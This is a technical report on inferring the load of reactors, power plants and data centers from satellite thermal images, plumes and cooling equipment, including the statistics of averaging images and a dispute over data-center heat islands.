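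Calculating the heat released through cooling water requires both the water's flow rate and its temperature rise. At full power, the reactor would generate 5 MW of electricity and send about 20 MW of heat to the river, enough to warm one cubic meter of water per second by 4.8 °C. If the operators halved the flow, the same temperature rise would mean only 10 MW of heat. The area of melted ice isn't enough to determine the heat output, because the weather and the river's current also affect how much ice melts.

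Ha and colleagues tried to measure the temperature rise at the light water reactor from five Landsat images. They corrected for emissivity and the atmosphere using several methods, whose results for the same outlet differed by up to 3.9 °C. With the most accurate method, the outlet was 2.19 to 2.79 °C warmer than the intake on the two days with discharge, and 0.45 to 1.40 °C warmer on the three days without it. They had no visible image for one of those three days and inferred from nearby dates that there was no discharge. The two ranges do not overlap, but Ha and colleagues put the error of the difference at ±2.2 °C, so a reading of 2.5 °C is consistent with a rise anywhere from 0.3 to 4.7 °C.

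Sharper thermal images helped locate the heat but did not settle whether the light water reactor was running. In late 2023, SatVu's HotSat-1 showed a warm plume from the light water reactor, larger and hotter than the one from the 5 MWe reactor. The light water reactor's dome was much less distinct. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes thermal activity over both reactors. But 38 North, using SatVu's images, found that the only discernible heat at the light water reactor's buildings was in what appeared to be its electrical switchyard.

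38 North doubted that the dome's containment, about 0.9 meters thick, could hide the heat entirely. It thought it more likely that the reactor was still undergoing tests or was running at low power, but the images could not show which.

That disagreement continued into 2025. The discharge from the light water reactor started and stopped several times, and 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) attributed this to testing before the operators loaded nuclear fuel. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) reports that the IAEA's director general said the reactor had operated stably until early August 2025. The IAEA's interpretation has better support, because melted ice and steam had already shown that the discharged water was warm in December 2023, but Burkhard and Bridges treat the reactor's power as unknown.

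### A running reactor with a cold roof

Between April and August 2025, North Korea renovated the 5 MWe reactor's building. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reported that rust and soil had disappeared from its roof and walls while warm water continued to flow into the river. Bruce Songhak Chung, a South Korean remote-sensing analyst, then found that the building looked unusually cold in Landsat images. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* and a second article by Chung for Daily NK, published in 2026, give these readings:

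| Date | Reactor building | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | 22 to 23 °C | Area average of 19 °C |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4 °C | Water near the outlet at 8 °C; building below the area average |
| 21 December 2025 | −5 to −6 °C | River at 0 to −1 °C |
| 22 January 2026 | −14 to −15 °C | About the same as the forest across the river |

Other evidence shows that the reactor was running. Burkhard and Bridges found hot discharge and steam from the turbine building in an image from 5 December. In late January, Chung saw melted snow and ice along the riverbank. An analyst who had only the thermal images of the building could have concluded that the reactor was off.

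Chung attributes the cold surface to thermal cladding, or insulation on the walls and roof. This would fit the readings, because insulation keeps heat inside until ventilation or cooling water removes it. But 38 North could confirm only that workers had resealed or replaced the roof and painted the walls.

A change in the roof's emissivity could instead explain why it looked colder. Suppose the roof is at 0 °C under a clear winter sky that emits as much thermal radiation as a surface at −60 °C. If the old roof had an emissivity of 0.95 and the new one has 0.84, the new roof will look about 5 °C colder at the same true temperature. If the roof fills only half of the pixel, the new emissivity would have to be about 0.73 to produce the same effect. Bare metal could easily be that low. But Chung describes the new surfaces as brightly colored, which counts against this explanation because most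 colored paints have an emissivity near 0.9.

Brighter surfaces also absorb less sunlight than rust and soil, which can make them cooler in Landsat's daytime images. The weaker autumn sun may also explain part of the change from April to November. The comparison with the river is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unheated building in freezing weather is normally colder than unfrozen water. On 21 December the air temperature ranged from −2 to −7 °C, so the building was about as cold as the air. Landsat had also detected no clear heat from the reactor before the renovation, for example in February 2023.

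Insulation is therefore plausible but unproven. Thermal images taken at night would remove the effect of sunlight. Snow would reduce differences in emissivity, because it gives every roof nearly the same surface. If the reactor roof kept its snow as long as the roofs of unheated buildings nearby, little heat could be escaping through it.

None of these tests would show why North Korea renovated the building. Chung leans toward concealment in the first article, but leaves open in the second whether the purpose was to save heat or hinder surveillance. Insulation does both, and ordinary repairs to a neglected roof could also have reduced heat loss.

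### Weighing a missing signal

The Landsat study suggests that a missing signal is only weak evidence that the reactor is off. The method fails to give a strong signal in about half to two-thirds of operating months, and we can assume that it never gives one when the reactor is off. If an analyst already puts the chance that the reactor is off at 10%, based on other evidence, an image without a strong signal raises that chance only to roughly 14% to 17%.

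More thermal images of the same roof may help less than a different kind of evidence, because insulation or low emissivity would hide the heat in all of them. Discharge and melted ice together show that the cooling water is flowing and warm, but they are not fully independent because both depend on that water. Steam from the turbine hall is a separate sign that the reactor is producing heat.

When the signs conflict, warm discharge should count for more than a cold roof, because the reactor can't run for long without getting rid of its heat. But discharge seen a week before a thermal image can't show that the reactor was running when the satellite took the image, because the reactor may have shut down in between. The IAEA counted eleven shutdowns of only a few days each in its 2024 reporting period. A three-day shutdown has only a three-in-eight chance of coinciding with a Landsat pass, even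 if the sky is always clear.

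## Turning single images into an average over weeks or months

Analysts estimate load over weeks or months by averaging the estimates from many images. In tests on power plants, however, most of the error left after averaging was common to all images of a plant, so more images would not have reduced it.

### Averaging out random errors

If each estimate of load has a typical error s and the errors are independent, the average of N estimates has a typical error, called the *standard error*, of

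s/√N

Twenty estimates of utilization with an error of 0.20 each have a standard error of 0.045. Halving that again would take 80 images.

The value of s has to include both the error in reading one image, e, and the variation in the load, v, because even twenty perfect measurements of a plant whose output rises and falls would miss its true average. The two combine as s = √(e² + v²).

*Pixel Size and Revisit Rate Requirements for Monitoring Power Plant CO2 Emissions* (2019) gives v for the 50 highest-emitting power plants in the United States, based on hourly chimney measurements. After the researchers removed the regular daily and seasonal cycles, hourly emissions varied by 31% of a plant's average. They then turned the standard error around to find how many images an analyst needs for an accuracy of ±d with 95% confidence:

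N = (1.96 × s/d)²

With an error of 10% in reading each image, s is about 33%, which gives these numbers:

| Accuracy wanted for the annual average | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| ±20% | 11 |
| ±15% | 19 |
| ±10% | 41 |

Better sensors would not reduce the number of images needed by much, because even perfect readings would require about 16 images to estimate the average load to within ±15%. Two images would be enough if the load never changed, but an analyst can't assume that when checking a claim that the load is steady.

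The scatter of the estimates is a partial test of whether the load was steady. Suppose a method has a known error of 0.20 per image. If 20 estimates scatter by about 0.20, the load was probably fairly steady. If they scatter by 0.30, the load itself probably varied by about 0.22. An error that is the same in every image doesn't add to the scatter, so a standard error calculated from the scatter leaves that error out.

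For exhaust gas, analysts can average the images before estimating emissions. The 2019 study simulated carbon dioxide images of a plant emitting 6 million tonnes a year, too little for its plume to stand out clearly in a single image. The researchers rotated six images so that the wind always pointed the same way, then averaged them. The plume became visible, and the error fell from 29% to 11.5%. The simulation assumed purely random noise and a constant emission rate, so the improvement is a best case.

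### Errors that all images of a site share

Climate TRACE's plume models are a test of how much averaging helps in practice. According to the image counts in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, the team had about 76,000 usable images of 74 plants with cooling towers over eight years, or roughly ten per plant every 30 days. Utilization estimates from single images were off by about 0.21. If those errors were independent, averaging ten estimates would reduce the error to about 0.07.

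Changes in load within the month also add to the expected error. Hourly utilization varied by 0.34 across the training images and monthly utilization by 0.27, so utilization varied by about √(0.34² − 0.27²), or 0.20, within a month. Including this variation raises the expected error of the 30-day average to 0.09. The actual error was 0.15, so the images of a plant must have shared an error of about 0.12.

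Some of that shared error could come from a month's weather, which would average out over a year, but most of the error remained. Independent errors would have shrunk to less than 0.03 over a year, but the annual estimates for plants in the training set were off by 0.12 in Europe and 0.17 in the United States. These annual figures combine tower plants with stack plants, whose estimates are less accurate, but that can't explain such a large gap. Much of the error must therefore be specific to each plant.

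Bias accounts for about 60% of the squared error in the 30-day estimates at the four stack plants outside the training set, and more images would not have removed that bias.

If b is the typical size of the shared bias, the total error of an average is

√(s²/N + b²)

### A 90-day estimate

Suppose an analyst has 20 clear images of a facility from a 90-day period. The utilization estimate from each image has a random error of 0.20, and all the estimates share a bias of about 0.10 in an unknown direction. The total error of their average is √(0.20²/20 + 0.10²), or about 0.11.

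| Number of images | Random error of the average | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If the estimates average 0.90 and the operator claims 0.60, the gap is 2.7 times the total error. A facility that really ran at 0.60 would produce an average that high only about 0.3% of the time, so the analyst can reject the claim. If the operator claims 0.80, the gap is smaller than the total error. A facility running at 0.80 would produce an average of 0.90 or higher about 18% of the time, so the images aren't enough to tell whether the claim is true.

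The analyst needs a gap of about 0.21 to reject a claim with 95% confidence, and would still need a gap of 0.20 with unlimited images.

The example is somewhat optimistic. If the load varied by 0.20 during the period, the total error would rise to 0.12. The example also assumes a shared bias of 0.10, slightly less than the 0.12 implied by the tower results. The tower models pull estimates toward the average, which alone would make the estimate for a plant running at 0.90 about 0.14 too low.

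Changes in utilization are easier to measure than its level, because a constant bias cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from another for the same facility. The difference between two 90-day averages, each from 20 images, has an error of about 0.06. An analyst could therefore be confident that utilization had fallen by 0.20 without knowing whether it fell from 0.90 to 0.70 or from 0.80 to 0.60.

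### Images that are close together or unevenly spread

Twenty images from consecutive days contain less information than 20 images spread over three months. A plant that is under repair today will probably be under repair tomorrow, and a dry spell can shrink its plume all week. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, 20 images from consecutive days are worth about 7 independent ones, while 20 spread evenly over 90 days are worth about 18.

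Images taken a few hours apart can be even more closely related. *Towards space based verification of CO2 emissions from strong localized sources* (Velazco, Buchwitz and colleagues, 2011) points out that a typical wind of 3 meters per second carries exhaust only about 22 kilometers in two hours. A second satellite arriving two hours after the first could measure some of the same gas.

Clouds also make the images unevenly spread over time. Suppose 15 of the 20 images come from a sunny month in which the facility ran at 0.90, and 5 come from the other two months, when it ran at 0.60. The simple average is 0.83, but the true average is 0.70. The analyst can correct this by first averaging within each month or week, then averaging the results.

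Weighting the available images can't reveal how a facility ran during a period without any. If a facility ran at 0.90 of capacity for 60 days and clouds hid it for the next 30, its 90-day average could be anywhere from 0.60, if it shut down, to 0.93, if it ran at full capacity. In annual averages, the missing period is often a season. For example, Climate TRACE discards images of stacks taken in hot weather. If a plant runs at 0.80 during four hot months and 0.50 the rest of the year, it averages 0.60, but images from the cooler months alone would give 0.50.

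Power plants might also run differently on clear and cloudy days. Velazco and colleagues found that emissions differed by only about 3% between the two, averaged over US plants in 2008, but the United States had little solar power then. On a grid with many solar panels, fuel-burning plants may run harder when clouds cut solar output, so an analyst who sees only clear days would underestimate their average emissions.

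### The same hour every time

The morning passes of Landsat, Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope can cause a large bias. Suppose a plant runs at 0.90 for 16 hours a day and drops to 0.40 for 8 hours at night. Its average is 0.73, but every morning image shows it at 0.90. The resulting bias of 0.17 is larger than the total error in the 90-day example.

Velazco and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for real plants. They simulated passes by CarbonSat, a proposed carbon dioxide satellite that would cross each site in the early afternoon. They took each plant's reported hourly emissions at the time of every cloud-free pass, averaged them, and compared the result with the plant's true annual total. Any difference was a *sampling error*, caused only by the choice of moments. They calculated the random measurement error separately. For 157 large US plants, half had errors below these values:

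| Simulated satellites | Sampling error | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Five, passing two hours apart on the same day | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Five, one passing each day | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Using five satellites halved the random error but hardly changed the sampling error, because all of them measured during the day and the plants emitted about 9% less at night. Daily passes did slightly better than passes two hours apart because emissions varied more from day to day, especially between weekdays and weekends, than between morning and late afternoon.

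The Navajo power plant in Arizona emitted 20.43 million tonnes in 2008. The simulated estimate was 21.28 ± 0.65 million tonnes with one satellite and 21.23 ± 0.23 million with enough satellites for one pass a day. The extra satellites cut the standard error by about two thirds but left the estimate about 4% too high, so the true total went from 1.3 standard errors below the estimate to 3.5 below.

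An analyst can correct for the hour when an image was taken with scale factors that the 2019 study derived from 50 US plants. These factors are averages, so they could be badly wrong for a single plant, and they apply only where operators follow a similar daily pattern.

### Ruling out idle periods

To estimate how much of the time a facility was idle, an analyst only needs to classify each image as showing it operating or idle. Suppose 20 images taken at random moments all show it operating. If the facility was idle for a share p of the time, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the facility was idle for less than about 14% of the period, or 12 to 13 days out of 90. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 images, all showing the facility operating.

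This calculation assumes that an idle facility never looks active. If it looks active a quarter of the time, perhaps because the operator leaves pumps or fans running, the limit rises from 14% to 19%.

Whether images catch a single long shutdown depends more on their dates than on their number. Twenty images spaced evenly over 90 days would catch any shutdown longer than about four and a half days. If clouds leave a 15-day gap, the same number of images could miss a two-week shutdown.

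The images must also come from all hours of the day. Twenty daytime images limit the idle share of the daytime to 14%, but a facility that shut down for 12 hours every night would appear to be running in every image while being idle half the time. Without information about the nights, the limit for the whole period is 57%. Even images from all hours would show only that the facility was on, not how hard it was running.

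### How many clear images to expect

In *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data*, Li and Chen (2020) counted Landsat 8's clear views of three places in 2018. The table converts their counts to 90 days. The assumptions are that Landsat 9 gets as many clear views as Landsat 8, and that the Sentinel-2 pair passes every five days with the same share of clear views.

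| Place | Clear views by Landsat 8 in 2018 | Two Landsats, 90 days | Two Landsats and two Sentinel-2s, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara, Algeria | 43 of 46 | 21 | 38 |
| Southern Sweden | 16 of 44 | 8 | 14 |
| Amazon, Brazil | 9 of 23 | 4 | 11 |

The Algerian site has twice as many passes as the Brazilian one because it lies where the strips covered by neighboring orbits overlap. An analyst should therefore check a site's exact position as well as its climate.

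Only the Landsats record thermal infrared, so an analyst measuring heat would have about 21 images in the Sahara and 4 in the Amazon. With the errors from the 90-day example, the total error in average load is 0.11 in the Sahara and 0.14 in the Amazon, a modest difference. The number of images affects estimates of idle time much more. If every image shows the facility operating, the upper limit on the idle share is 13% with 21 images and 53% with 4.

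These counts are yearly averages, so they can be misleading for a particular season. *Global overview of usable Landsat and Sentinel-2 data for 1982–2023* (Lewińska, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) is a better basis for planning. It records whether each satellite family had a usable view, on each day, of each of 475,150 points on land, spaced about 20 kilometers apart from north to south. A free online tool counts the usable views of a chosen place between any two dates. *Global overview of cloud-, snow-, and shade-free Landsat (1982-2024) and Sentinel-2 (2015-2024)* extends the data by a year. For a more recent period, the same months in earlier years are a reasonable guide.

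The tool may undercount views of industrial sites. Lewińska and colleagues designed it for vegetation studies, so they excluded snow-covered ground, where an analyst could still see plumes or warm roofs. Their cloud filters for Sentinel-2 can also mistake buildings for clouds.

Satellites that measure carbon dioxide provide far fewer usable views. In 2011, Velazco and colleagues expected 50 passes a year over a mid-latitude plant, of which about 15 to 35 would be clear. *Pixel Size and Revisit Rate Requirements for Monitoring Power Plant CO2 Emissions* lowered the estimate to about five usable passes a year, partly because only 7 to 12% of OCO-2's measurements passed all quality checks. At that rate, an analyst would need about four satellites to get the 19 views required for an annual average within 15%.

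### What more data would fix

Using more satellites reduces random error and shortens the gaps between clear images. In Li and Chen's analysis, the typical interval between passes, ignoring clouds, is 8 days with two Landsats and 2.3 days with two Landsats and two Sentinel-2s. Adding satellites that pass at the same hour does not remove the overpass-hour bias.

Adding night images removes the bias that comes from using only morning images. For the plant that drops to 0.40 at night, an analyst could take 10 images during its busy hours and 10 during its quiet hours, then weight the two averages by the number of hours each represents. The random error would be 0.047, almost the same as with 20 morning images, and the bias of 0.17 would disappear. The analyst needs thermal images for this, such as those HotSat-2 takes on request, because plumes aren't visible in the dark and carbon dioxide instruments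 that rely on sunlight don't work then. Geostationary satellites can observe a site many times a day, but those that measure reflected sunlight also don't work at night.

Only a comparison with the site's own meters can remove the shared bias. If the operator provides metered load for the exact times of 20 images, the analyst can calculate the average difference between the estimates and the meter, then subtract it from later estimates. The correction has a random error of 0.20/√20, or 0.045. Combined with the random error of 20 new images, the total error is 0.06 instead of 0.11. The smallest gap that the analyst can detect with 95% confidence falls from about 0.21 to 0.12, which is still slightly too large to tell 0.90 from 0.80. With 40 images for calibration and 40 for the estimate, it falls to 0.09, which is small enough.

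The calibration has to cover similar weather and the same range of loads, since a method that is accurate at half load may give estimates that are too low at full load. The calibration also stops being valid when the operator changes the site, for example by adding cooling equipment or resurfacing a roof.

If the operator reports hourly load for the whole period, the analyst can use the images as spot checks instead. Velazco and colleagues note that comparing each satellite measurement with the report for the same hour eliminates the sampling error, because the analyst no longer has to infer what happened between passes. But the analyst can check only the hours when a satellite passed, so an operator who knows the satellites' schedules could report those hours accurately and falsify the others. Some of the checks should therefore come at times the operator can't predict.

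## Looking for data center heat in coarse satellite records

Averaging images of a data center helps only if each image contains some sign of load. Analysts can look for that sign in free but coarse thermal records from Landsat and from MODIS, a sensor on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters across. MODIS's are about 1 kilometer across, but it observes almost all land both day and night. Both records also show most sites before construction, so an analyst can compare the same ground with and without a data center.

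In March 2026, researchers using MODIS data reported a strong heat signal around thousands of data centers. Another team disputed this in November. The two teams disagree about whether data centers warm their neighborhoods, but the same evidence is also relevant to whether coarse satellite images can reveal how hard a data center is running.

### The heat island claim

In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) used MODIS land surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-meter grid. Land surface temperature is the temperature of the surfaces visible from above, such as soil, leaves or a roof. On a sunny day it can be many degrees higher than the air temperature.

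The team started with more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, where other sources of heat would confuse the result. After removing outliers and faulty data, they had 6,733 data points. They averaged the readings by month, removed the seasonal cycle and calculated the change at each site:

Change = temperature in a given month − average temperature over the previous *k* months

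The main result used a baseline of *k* = 60 months, or five years. Around the month when each data center began operating, the land was on average 2.07 °C warmer than before, ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. With baselines of one to ten years, the average was between 2.03 and 2.12 °C. The warming was 1 °C at a distance of 4.5 km, fell to 30% of its peak by 7 km and reached as far as 10 km.

*Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, *Fortune*, 2026) put the number of people affected at 343 million, which is the number living within 10 km of the data centers.

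Marinoni and colleagues assumed that heat from the servers caused the warming. If so, the result would be very useful for estimating load, because a warm patch with a radius of 4.5 km covers more than 60 MODIS pixels and its temperature should rise and fall with the data center's power.

### How much ground the heat could warm

A surface near 300 K (27 °C) radiates about 6 watts per square meter more for each degree it warms, so keeping the ground 1 °C warmer takes at least that much extra heat. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers 314 square kilometers, so 150 MW of heat spread evenly over it comes to about 0.5 watts per square meter. Even if all that heat went into the ground, it would warm the ground by only 0.08 °C.

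The table repeats this calculation for smaller circles and for a 15 MW data center. The last column gives the warming that Marinoni and colleagues found at the edge of each circle, so the average warming inside would be higher. Andy Masley read the 1.6 km value from their graph. Futurism's *Hot Commodity* describes him as a frequent critic of claims about AI's environmental impact.

| Radius | Most that 150 MW could warm the ground | Most that 15 MW could warm the ground | Reported warming at the edge |
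|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km | 3.1 °C | 0.3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 4.5 km | 0.4 °C | 0.04 °C | 1 °C |
| 7 km | 0.16 °C | 0.02 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 10 km | 0.08 °C | 0.01 °C | Limit of the effect |

The 15 MW column better represents the sites in the study, most of which are around 10 to 20 MW and predate the AI boom, according to Judge (2026) in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, but the reported warming would be too large even if the sites were much bigger. At 4.5 km, it is more than twice what a 150 MW site could cause and 25 times what a 15 MW site could.

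The true limits are much lower because wind also cools the ground and most of the exhaust air rises and blows away. Masley estimates that outdoor surfaces in a light breeze lose at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, and assumes that 2 to 5% of a data center's heat reaches the ground within 1.6 km. On those figures, a 100 MW data center would warm that ground by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. The limits in the table don't depend on the assumed 2 to 5%.

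This argument rules out warming over many kilometers, but not at the facility. Spread over a single 500-meter pixel, 150 MW is 600 watts per square meter, more than enough to produce any warming in the study. Whether the pixel looks warmer depends on how much of that heat passes through surfaces the satellite can see. For the 147 MW building in the first section, a roof 10 °C warmer than the ground would radiate only about 2% of the building's heat.

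### What else could look like 2 °C of warming

A new building can change a pixel's temperature before anyone installs a server. Masley assumes that sunlit roofs and pavement are 20 °C warmer than the grass they replace. In a 500-meter pixel, 25,000 square meters of roofs and pavement would then raise the average temperature by 2 °C, and 112,500 square meters would raise it by 9 °C, even if the unbuilt land did not warm. Both areas are realistic for data center sites.

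This explanation needs far more construction to account for the warming at a distance. Raising the average temperature within 4.5 km by 1 °C would take about 3.2 square kilometers of new roofs and pavement, equivalent to more than 60 roofs of 50,000 square meters each. Some regions did change that much. In Aragón, Spain, one of the study's examples, Masley points to a 6.5-square-kilometer solar project near Zaragoza. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with places that gained warehouses or factories instead, so they could not separate the effect of data centers from that of general development.

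The timing is harder to explain. The full 2 °C of warming was present in the month the data centers opened, but operators usually add servers over months or years, so their heat should have produced a gradual rise. Roofs and car parks, which Judge considers sufficient to explain the size of the warming, should also have produced a gradual rise, and before the opening. Masley first suggested that builders finish roofs and paving last, then withdrew the idea and called the jump a mystery. The opening dates may be wrong, since a database could easily record when construction ended rather than when the servers started.

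The spread of the results suggests that the data processing may also be at fault. Every site was at least 0.3 °C warmer in its opening month than its earlier average. But weather alone can make a month a degree or more cooler than usual, so some of the thousands of sites should have cooled by chance.

The reported warming also doesn't vary with data center size the way a load signal should. A 100 MW data center releases ten times as much heat as a 10 MW one, but Marinoni and colleagues give a 95% range for the warming of only 1.5 to 2.4 °C. If that range describes individual sites rather than the uncertainty of their average, an analyst could not use the warming to tell a large data center from a small one, let alone a busy one from an idle one.

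### Cooler by day and unchanged at night

Jiawei Jing and colleagues tested the claim at data centers in Japan's largest hub, near Tokyo, and published their results in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), they used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centers built between 2011 and 2025 with control sites, and analyzed day and night readings separately.

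| Measurement | Change in surface temperature |
|---|---|
| Day, at the data centers | 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler |
| Night, directly over the data centers | Negligible |
| Night, across several kilometers of the cluster | Less than 0.3 °C warmer |

The researchers attribute the daytime cooling to modern roofs, which reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. This contradicts Masley's assumption that buildings are warmer than grass, at least for these sites. Construction can apparently warm or cool a site, depending on the roof and what was there before. An analyst who took surface temperature as a sign of load would have concluded that these sites gave off less heat after the data centers opened.

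Jing and colleagues also calculated that warming on the scale of the earlier claim would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release. The simple balance above gives a similar answer. A circle of 4.5 km radius that warmed by 1 °C would lose about 380 MW more through radiation alone, which is 19 to 38 times the heat from a 10 to 20 MW site.

The best evidence about the cause of the warming comes from tests in dry and continental climates. Nighttime ground temperatures there rose during construction, before the servers were in place, so server load can't have caused that rise. The pattern matched that of ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses.

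A negligible change in temperature at night is weaker evidence that no heat reached the roof, because a new roof can look colder than it is. If its emissivity is 0.1 lower than that of the field it replaced, the roof can look about 5 °C too cold under a clear sky. A roof filling a fifth of a pixel would then lower the pixel's apparent temperature by about 1 °C, enough to hide modest warming from the equipment. Control sites with the same kind of roof would reveal this apparent cooling.

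Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, which could benefit from evidence that data centers don't heat their surroundings. The sample is also small, with twelve sites in one hub. No scientific reply seems to have appeared in the month since publication, so the exact temperatures need independent confirmation. The finding that data centers cannot warm land for 10 km around them doesn't need that confirmation, because it follows from the energy balance.

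### The heat is in the air

Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees* reports that David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University drove temperature sensors around data centers and nearby neighborhoods in Phoenix, Arizona, from June to October 2025. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than the air around it. Gizmodo's *Data Centers Can Make Neighborhoods Up to 4 Degrees Hotter, Study Finds* reports that nearby air warmed by up to 2 °C.

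Jing and colleagues found less warming, under 1 °C within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents in dry climates. Both results are physically plausible, because the warming depends on how far the exhaust has spread. If a wind of 3 meters per second carries away 150 MW of heat in a plume 1 km wide and 100 meters deep, the air in the plume is about 0.4 °C warmer, or 0.8 °C if the plume is half as wide.

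This warm air is directly connected to load, but, as with cooling tower exhaust, thermal satellites mostly measure what is behind it, here the ground or roof below, which the air may hardly warm.

### Comparing nights before and after switch-on

Daytime images are a poor basis for a test because sunlight can affect the roof's temperature more than load does. If dust reduces the share of sunlight that a white roof reflects from 70% to 60%, the roof absorbs an extra 100 watts per square meter under a noon sun of 1,000 watts per square meter. At Masley's rate of heat loss, this makes the roof 7 to 10 °C warmer. If the roof fills a fifth of a 500-meter pixel, the pixel warms by 1.3 to 2 °C. An analyst could mistake this for a rise in load, or mistake the cooling after a wash or repainting for a shutdown.

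Night images avoid most of this error, especially shortly before dawn, when concrete has released much of the heat it stored during the day. The analyst should compare nights after the building is complete but before the servers start with nights after they start. Comparing an operating data center with the original field would include all the effects of construction. A similar building nearby, such as a warehouse, provides a correction for the weather:

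Load signal = change at the data center − change at the warehouse

If the data center's apparent temperature rises by 1.1 °C between the two periods and the warehouse's by 0.8 °C, the load signal is the difference, 0.3 °C. The analyst also needs to know when the servers reached substantial load, because a data center can open nearly empty.

The signal is likely to be small even at a large site. Suppose a 150 MW data center has 5,000 square meters of exposed cooling equipment, spread over a tenth of its roof, and that at full load the equipment is 10 °C warmer than when it is off. Suppose also that its temperature rises in proportion to load, and that each night's comparison with the warehouse has a random error of 1 °C. To detect a change of *d* degrees with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 2 × (1.96/*d*)² clear images in each period:

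| Pixel size | Signal at full load | Images per period to tell full load from off | Images per period to tell full load from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, filled by roof | 1 °C | 8 | 190 |
| 500 m | 0.2 °C | 190 | 4,800 |
| 1 km | 0.05 °C | 3,100 | 77,000 |

With 100-meter pixels, a few clear nights before and after switch-on might be enough to detect that a large data center had started. But Landsat takes too few night images to detect a fall to 80%. That would require 190 images, which would take more than four years to collect even if Landsat took one every eight days and the sky was always clear. On a 500-meter grid, it would require 4,800 images, or 13 years at one a night. A repainted roof or new equipment in that time would spoil the comparison. Commercial thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels avoid most of the dilution that makes such long series necessary.

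Coarse thermal images are better suited to detecting that a large building has replaced a field than to measuring how busy the building is, although visible images show the change more clearly. Thermal images taken at night might also reveal a large site switching on, if there is a good building to compare it with. But a warm or cool patch over a known data center is not evidence of how busy it is.

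## Reading a data center's fans, chillers and turbines up close

In coarse satellite images, the pixels that cover a data center's cooling equipment also cover the roof and nearby ground. Commercial satellites, aircraft and drones can take images sharp enough to show individual cooling units. Analysts use these images to estimate a site's capacity and find out which units are running, but estimating the load in megawatts is much harder.

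### From the chip to the air

In a liquid-cooled AI data center, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the server hall. Outdoor equipment then releases the heat to the air.

| Equipment | How it releases heat | What an analyst sees from above |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fans blow air across pipes of warm coolant | Rows of many small fans |
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor moves the heat into a hotter refrigerant, and fans blow air across its pipes | Rows of many small fans |
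| Mechanical draft tower | Fans move air past evaporating water | Fewer, larger fans, sometimes with a plume |

Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus built for OpenAI, uses air-cooled chillers and recirculates its water in a closed loop, according to the builder's description in *Vulcan Weekly Research* from SynMax, a company that sells data on energy projects.

The outdoor equipment has to follow the servers' load within minutes, because the coolant stores little heat. A loop with 1,000 cubic meters of water would warm by 5 °C in a little over two minutes if it absorbed 150 MW of heat and released none.

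### Counting fans to estimate capacity

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers and estimates their capacity mainly from their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can reject from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The researchers then calculate:

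IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

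At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard rule. That rule assumes the towers cool the water by about 5.6 °C. If Google designed them to cool it by 8 °C, the same flow would correspond to about 305 MW, so the permit is a less certain check than the close match suggests.

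Epoch AI's estimates were almost exact in the two cases, including Omaha, where it had what it considers the true cooling capacity. In other cases, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of a different reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch AI had tuned the model with the same reference data after finding larger errors, so the model could be less accurate at new sites. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

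For an estimated capacity of 150 MW, that range is 107 to 210 MW, so even an exact measurement of load would give only a rough utilization. A load of 120 MW would be 80% of capacity if the estimate were right, but 57% if capacity were 210 MW, and it would exceed a capacity of 107 MW.

The model can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. In the tower example earlier in the report, each kilogram of air carried away about 60 kilojoules, mostly in water vapor. Dry air that warms by 15 °C carries away only about 15 kilojoules per kilogram, so an analyst who mistakes dry equipment for a wet tower with the same airflow would estimate about four times the actual heat.

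Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design.

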